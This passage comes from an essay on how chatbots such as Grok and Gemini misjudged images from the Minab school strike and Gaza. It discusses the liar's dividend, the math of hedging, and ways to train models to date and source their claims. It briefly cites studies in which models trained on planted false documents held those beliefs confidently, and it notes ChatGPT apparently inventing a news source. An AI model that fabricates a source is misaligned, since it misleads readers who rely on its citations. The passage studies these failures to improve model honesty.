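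Grok and Gemini therefore made opposite mistakes about the same strike. A general instruction to distrust pictures from Minab might have corrected their answers about the funeral, but it would have given them another reason to reject the graves. In both cases they needed to say that they couldn't tell where the picture came from. Claude did this in a small NPR test, carried by Michigan Public (2025), during the 2025 war between Israel and Iran. It said it couldn't authenticate the material either way. ChatGPT and Gemini correctly said that one image wasn't from that war, but then assigned it to the wrong military operation.

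A wrong attribution can do more harm than an admission of ignorance, because people can quote it. In the summer of 2025, US senator Bernie Sanders posted two photographs of a starving child in Gaza. A user asked Grok what year they were from, and it replied that they showed Yemen in 2016. In *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake by Elon Musk's chatbot*, Atkinson (2025) traced them to Jehad Alshrafi, who took them for the Associated Press in Gaza City on 23 July 2025. The agency's picture library gives the place and date. By the time Atkinson traced them, people had spread Grok's answer on Facebook and other platforms as evidence that the photographs weren't from Gaza.

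Grok was also inconsistent. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* covers about 130,000 Grok posts about the conflict from 12 to 15 June 2025, nearly half of them on misinformation and verification. Users asked Grok 353 times about one AI-generated video of a destroyed airport, and it answered 312 times. It sometimes confirmed and denied the damage within the same minute. Before a Community Note appeared under the video, Grok said in 31 percent of its answers that the footage showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Its answers improved once it could cite the note, though it still sometimes called the footage real.

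In this case, disagreement between repeated answers was a useful warning. A system that generated ten answers and compared them before replying would probably have detected its uncertainty. But each user saw only one answer, with no sign that the next person might get the opposite.

DFRLab found that Grok consistently hedged about a claim that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and safe in Israel, saying in more than 170 answers that it couldn't verify this. That was reasonable, but the account behind the claim had posted it before as an April Fools' joke, and an answer that pointed this out would have been more helpful.

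### The liar's dividend

Fakes also make it easier to deny genuine evidence. Researchers named this the liar's dividend in 2018, when they predicted that people would exploit the existence of convincing fakes to dismiss real recordings. Alimardani and Rigot argue that a false accusation of fakery only has to create an "interval of doubt", because people have already formed a first impression by the time it is corrected.

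President Trump benefited from such doubt in the Minab case. *Trump Shrugs Off Minab Strike That Killed Over 100 Children* (Zhang, 2026) reports that he suggested in July that pictures of American munitions at the school were AI-generated, and told Fox News he didn't think anyone would ever be able to say what happened there. By then there was good evidence that the United States was responsible, some of it from US military investigators.

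People can also fabricate evidence that real images are fake. In April 2024, someone used AI to add a third leg to a photograph of an injured man at Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza, and others shared the result as proof that pictures of Palestinian victims were fake. An investigator found the original, but the altered version kept circulating. Honest mistakes can also make people doubt what is real. Accounts on Bluesky accused Saeed Ismail, a young man raising money for his family in Gaza, of being an AI creation because the English words embroidered on his blanket were garbled, although misspelled English is common on cheap textiles.

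Chatbots add to the problem when they treat every suspicious picture as AI-generated. Gemini 3.1 Pro told Full Fact that footage of a market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated, and repeated the claim after the fact check appeared. The footage showed a real fire from 2020, and only the caption was false. Crawlers can also collect accusations of fakery, so a later model could learn from them that the graves in Minab were fake.

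A hedge helps a reader only if it appears more often with false claims than with true ones:

odds that the claim is false after the hedge = odds before × p(hedge | false) / p(hedge | true).

If a chatbot says "I can't verify this" about 90 percent of false claims and 30 percent of true ones, the hedge triples the odds that a claim is false. If it says so about 90 percent of both, the odds don't change. But a reader may not know that the chatbot hedges equally often on both, and may take the hedge as a reason to doubt that a real massacre happened.

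### Three hedges and a dated statement

"I don't know" also leaves out the reason for the doubt. Suppose somebody asks who hit the school in Minab and how many people died. A model could hedge in at least three ways:

- "The date you mention is after my training data ends, so I can't confirm or rule out the strike."
- "Sources conflict about who was responsible and how many people died."
- "The figure of 168 dead comes from the Iranian authorities, who are a party to the war."

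The first answer is right for a model that has learned nothing about the strike and can't search. It explains why the model is unsure without denying that the strike happened. It would be misleading from a model that had found recent reports, because it would hide evidence the model could have shared. It also can't help with events shortly before the training cutoff.

The second is accurate but treats all disagreement as equal. Trump's remark conflicts with the evidence of a Tomahawk missile, but only the latter is evidence about the strike. The death tolls conflict less than they seem to. Democracy Now!'s *Trump Says Images of Bombed Iran School Could Be "AI"* (2026) reports an analysis by Forensic Architecture and Sky News that found at least 121 schoolchildren and 26 teachers among the dead. That minimum of 147 is compatible with Torpey's "more than 150" and the Iranian figure of 168.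 The only real conflict comes from the figure of more than 175 in South China Morning Post's *Trump casts doubt on US striking Iran school on war's first day* (2026).

The third hedge is the most informative, because the reader learns who made the claim and why to be careful with it. It was especially appropriate soon after the strike, when independent outlets had not been able to verify the details. By July, other investigators had examined the evidence, so the hedge was no longer a good reason to doubt that many children had died. A model that offered only this hedge would then understate what the evidence supports.

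A historian would give the claims with their sources and dates:

> Forensic Architecture and Sky News reported in July 2026 that at least 121 children and 26 teachers died. Iranian authorities put the death toll at 168. The two organizations identified a Tomahawk missile in footage of a second wave of strikes, and said only the United States had Tomahawks in the war. In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review also held the United States responsible. President Trump said in July that he didn't think anyone would ever be able to say what happened.

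This answer is longer, but readers can see which parts are well supported. If the Pentagon publishes its review next year, the statement about September 2026 will still be true, and readers can tell from its date that they should look for something newer. "The United States probably hit the school" has no date, so it could become outdated without readers noticing.

A good answer about a picture would assess the event and the image separately. The strike on Minab happened, the photograph of the graves is genuine, and the picture of the funeral is fake. A chatbot that gives the same verdict on all three will get at least one wrong. DFRLab describes how Grok found accurate reports of Iranian strikes from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN and concluded from them that an AI-generated video of collapsing buildings was authentic. The reports supported the claim of strikes but didn't mention the video.

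### When a model has no doubt to express

Confidence can't reveal every error, because a model that has thoroughly learned a false story may assign it as high a probability as a true one. In the experiment by Churina and colleagues, the share of ambiguous answers hardly changed as false text increased, and the Llama model in *Believe It or Not* less often declined to answer after training on false documents. Suppose a model gives a false account a probability of 95 percent. With a threshold of 0.75, the expected score for answering is 0.8 points, so a model that follows the scoring rule correctly will answer and lose 3 points.

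Checking related facts may not help either. The models in *Believe It or Not* applied most of their false claims in related tasks, so their answers to related questions could all agree and all be wrong. Xu and colleagues would detect this on settled facts, because they compare each answer with the truth. A developer who could only check whether the answers agreed might conclude that the model's belief was unusually robust.

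Doubt about recent events therefore has to depend on a claim's date, topic and source as well as on the model's confidence. A developer could write training conversations in which the model gives the date and origin of every claim about casualties, responsibility or captured territory from the six months before its cutoff, even when its confidence is high. The six-month limit is arbitrary, and some disputes last much longer, so the model should sometimes do the same for older events, depending on the topic. The developer could also put the cutoff and today's date in the model's instructions, so that it can calculate how much time has passed, though not what has changed.

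Teaching a model to name its sources is harder, because it often can't identify where it learned something. If training rewards it for naming a source, it may invent one, as ChatGPT apparently did with the Israeli outlet. It would be safer to train the model to name a source only when the page is in its context, and otherwise to say that it learned the claim in training and can't identify the origin. Source labels in the training data might eventually work better.

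A rule that has a model express doubt based on a claim's date and topic would also apply to many true claims. If a model has learned 1,000 claims about a recent war and 50 are false, the rule covers all 1,000. If the model refuses to answer, the user loses 950 true answers. If it gives each claim with a date and, where it can, a source, the user still gets those answers and has some way to check the other 50.
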